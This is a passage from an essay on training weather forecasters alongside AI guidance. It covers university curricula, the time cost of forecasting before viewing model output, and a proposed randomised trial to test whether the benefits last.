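In *Navigating Through Turbulence*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) recommend that universities keep physics and mathematics at the centre of the degree. They warn that departments that cut these subjects to make room for machine learning may produce graduates who can run models but not evaluate them. They also want students to learn to judge forecasts from many sources, including learned models. In one of their examples, a new scientist has to decide whether to trust a learned model's output by choosing a fair baseline and checking whether the probabilities are reliable and whether the model has smoothed away the extremes.

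Zhang and colleagues worry that AI will take over the routine forecasting and quality control that newcomers used to learn from. They acknowledge that lecturers in small departments have little time to write new courses, and suggest shared resources such as MetEd, the online lesson library run by UCAR's COMET programme. Their essay is informed opinion, and they concede that they know research and modelling better than operational forecasting.

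### What the practice costs

Spending ten minutes on a forecast before seeing the guidance, on each of 180 shifts, would take a forecaster 30 hours a year. Across the US National Weather Service, which usually has about 2,000 forecasters, that would total 60,000 hours, about half the time the agency's staff have spent on the Oklahoma team's courses since 2021. Doing it on one shift in five would take each forecaster six hours a year and still provide 36 scored cases. Simulator courses take people away from the desk for longer. In 2018 the National Weather Service allowed 12 hours for new forecasters' flash-flood training alone, and a short-staffed office has to cover those hours.

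Forecasters can also waste time practising tasks that machines will always do better. Kahneman and Klein note that algorithms outperform people when cues are weak, partly because algorithms apply the cues consistently. Predicting next week's temperature by hand is therefore a poor exercise. It makes more sense to practise using information that the guidance lacks, such as the latest radar and surface reports, and recognising when a situation is unusual. Forecasters never have to publish their first attempt, so the only loss from a bad one is the time spent on it.

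It is harder to know whether the benefits last. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes, and a forecaster who fills in a scoring sheet carefully in the first month may be careless by the sixth. To find out, a weather service could randomly choose 30 of its offices to use the sheet for a year. It would test forecasters from all its offices on archived cases, without guidance, before the year began, when it ended, and a year after that. If the 30 offices had lost their advantage by the last test, forecasters would need to keep using the sheet throughout their careers.
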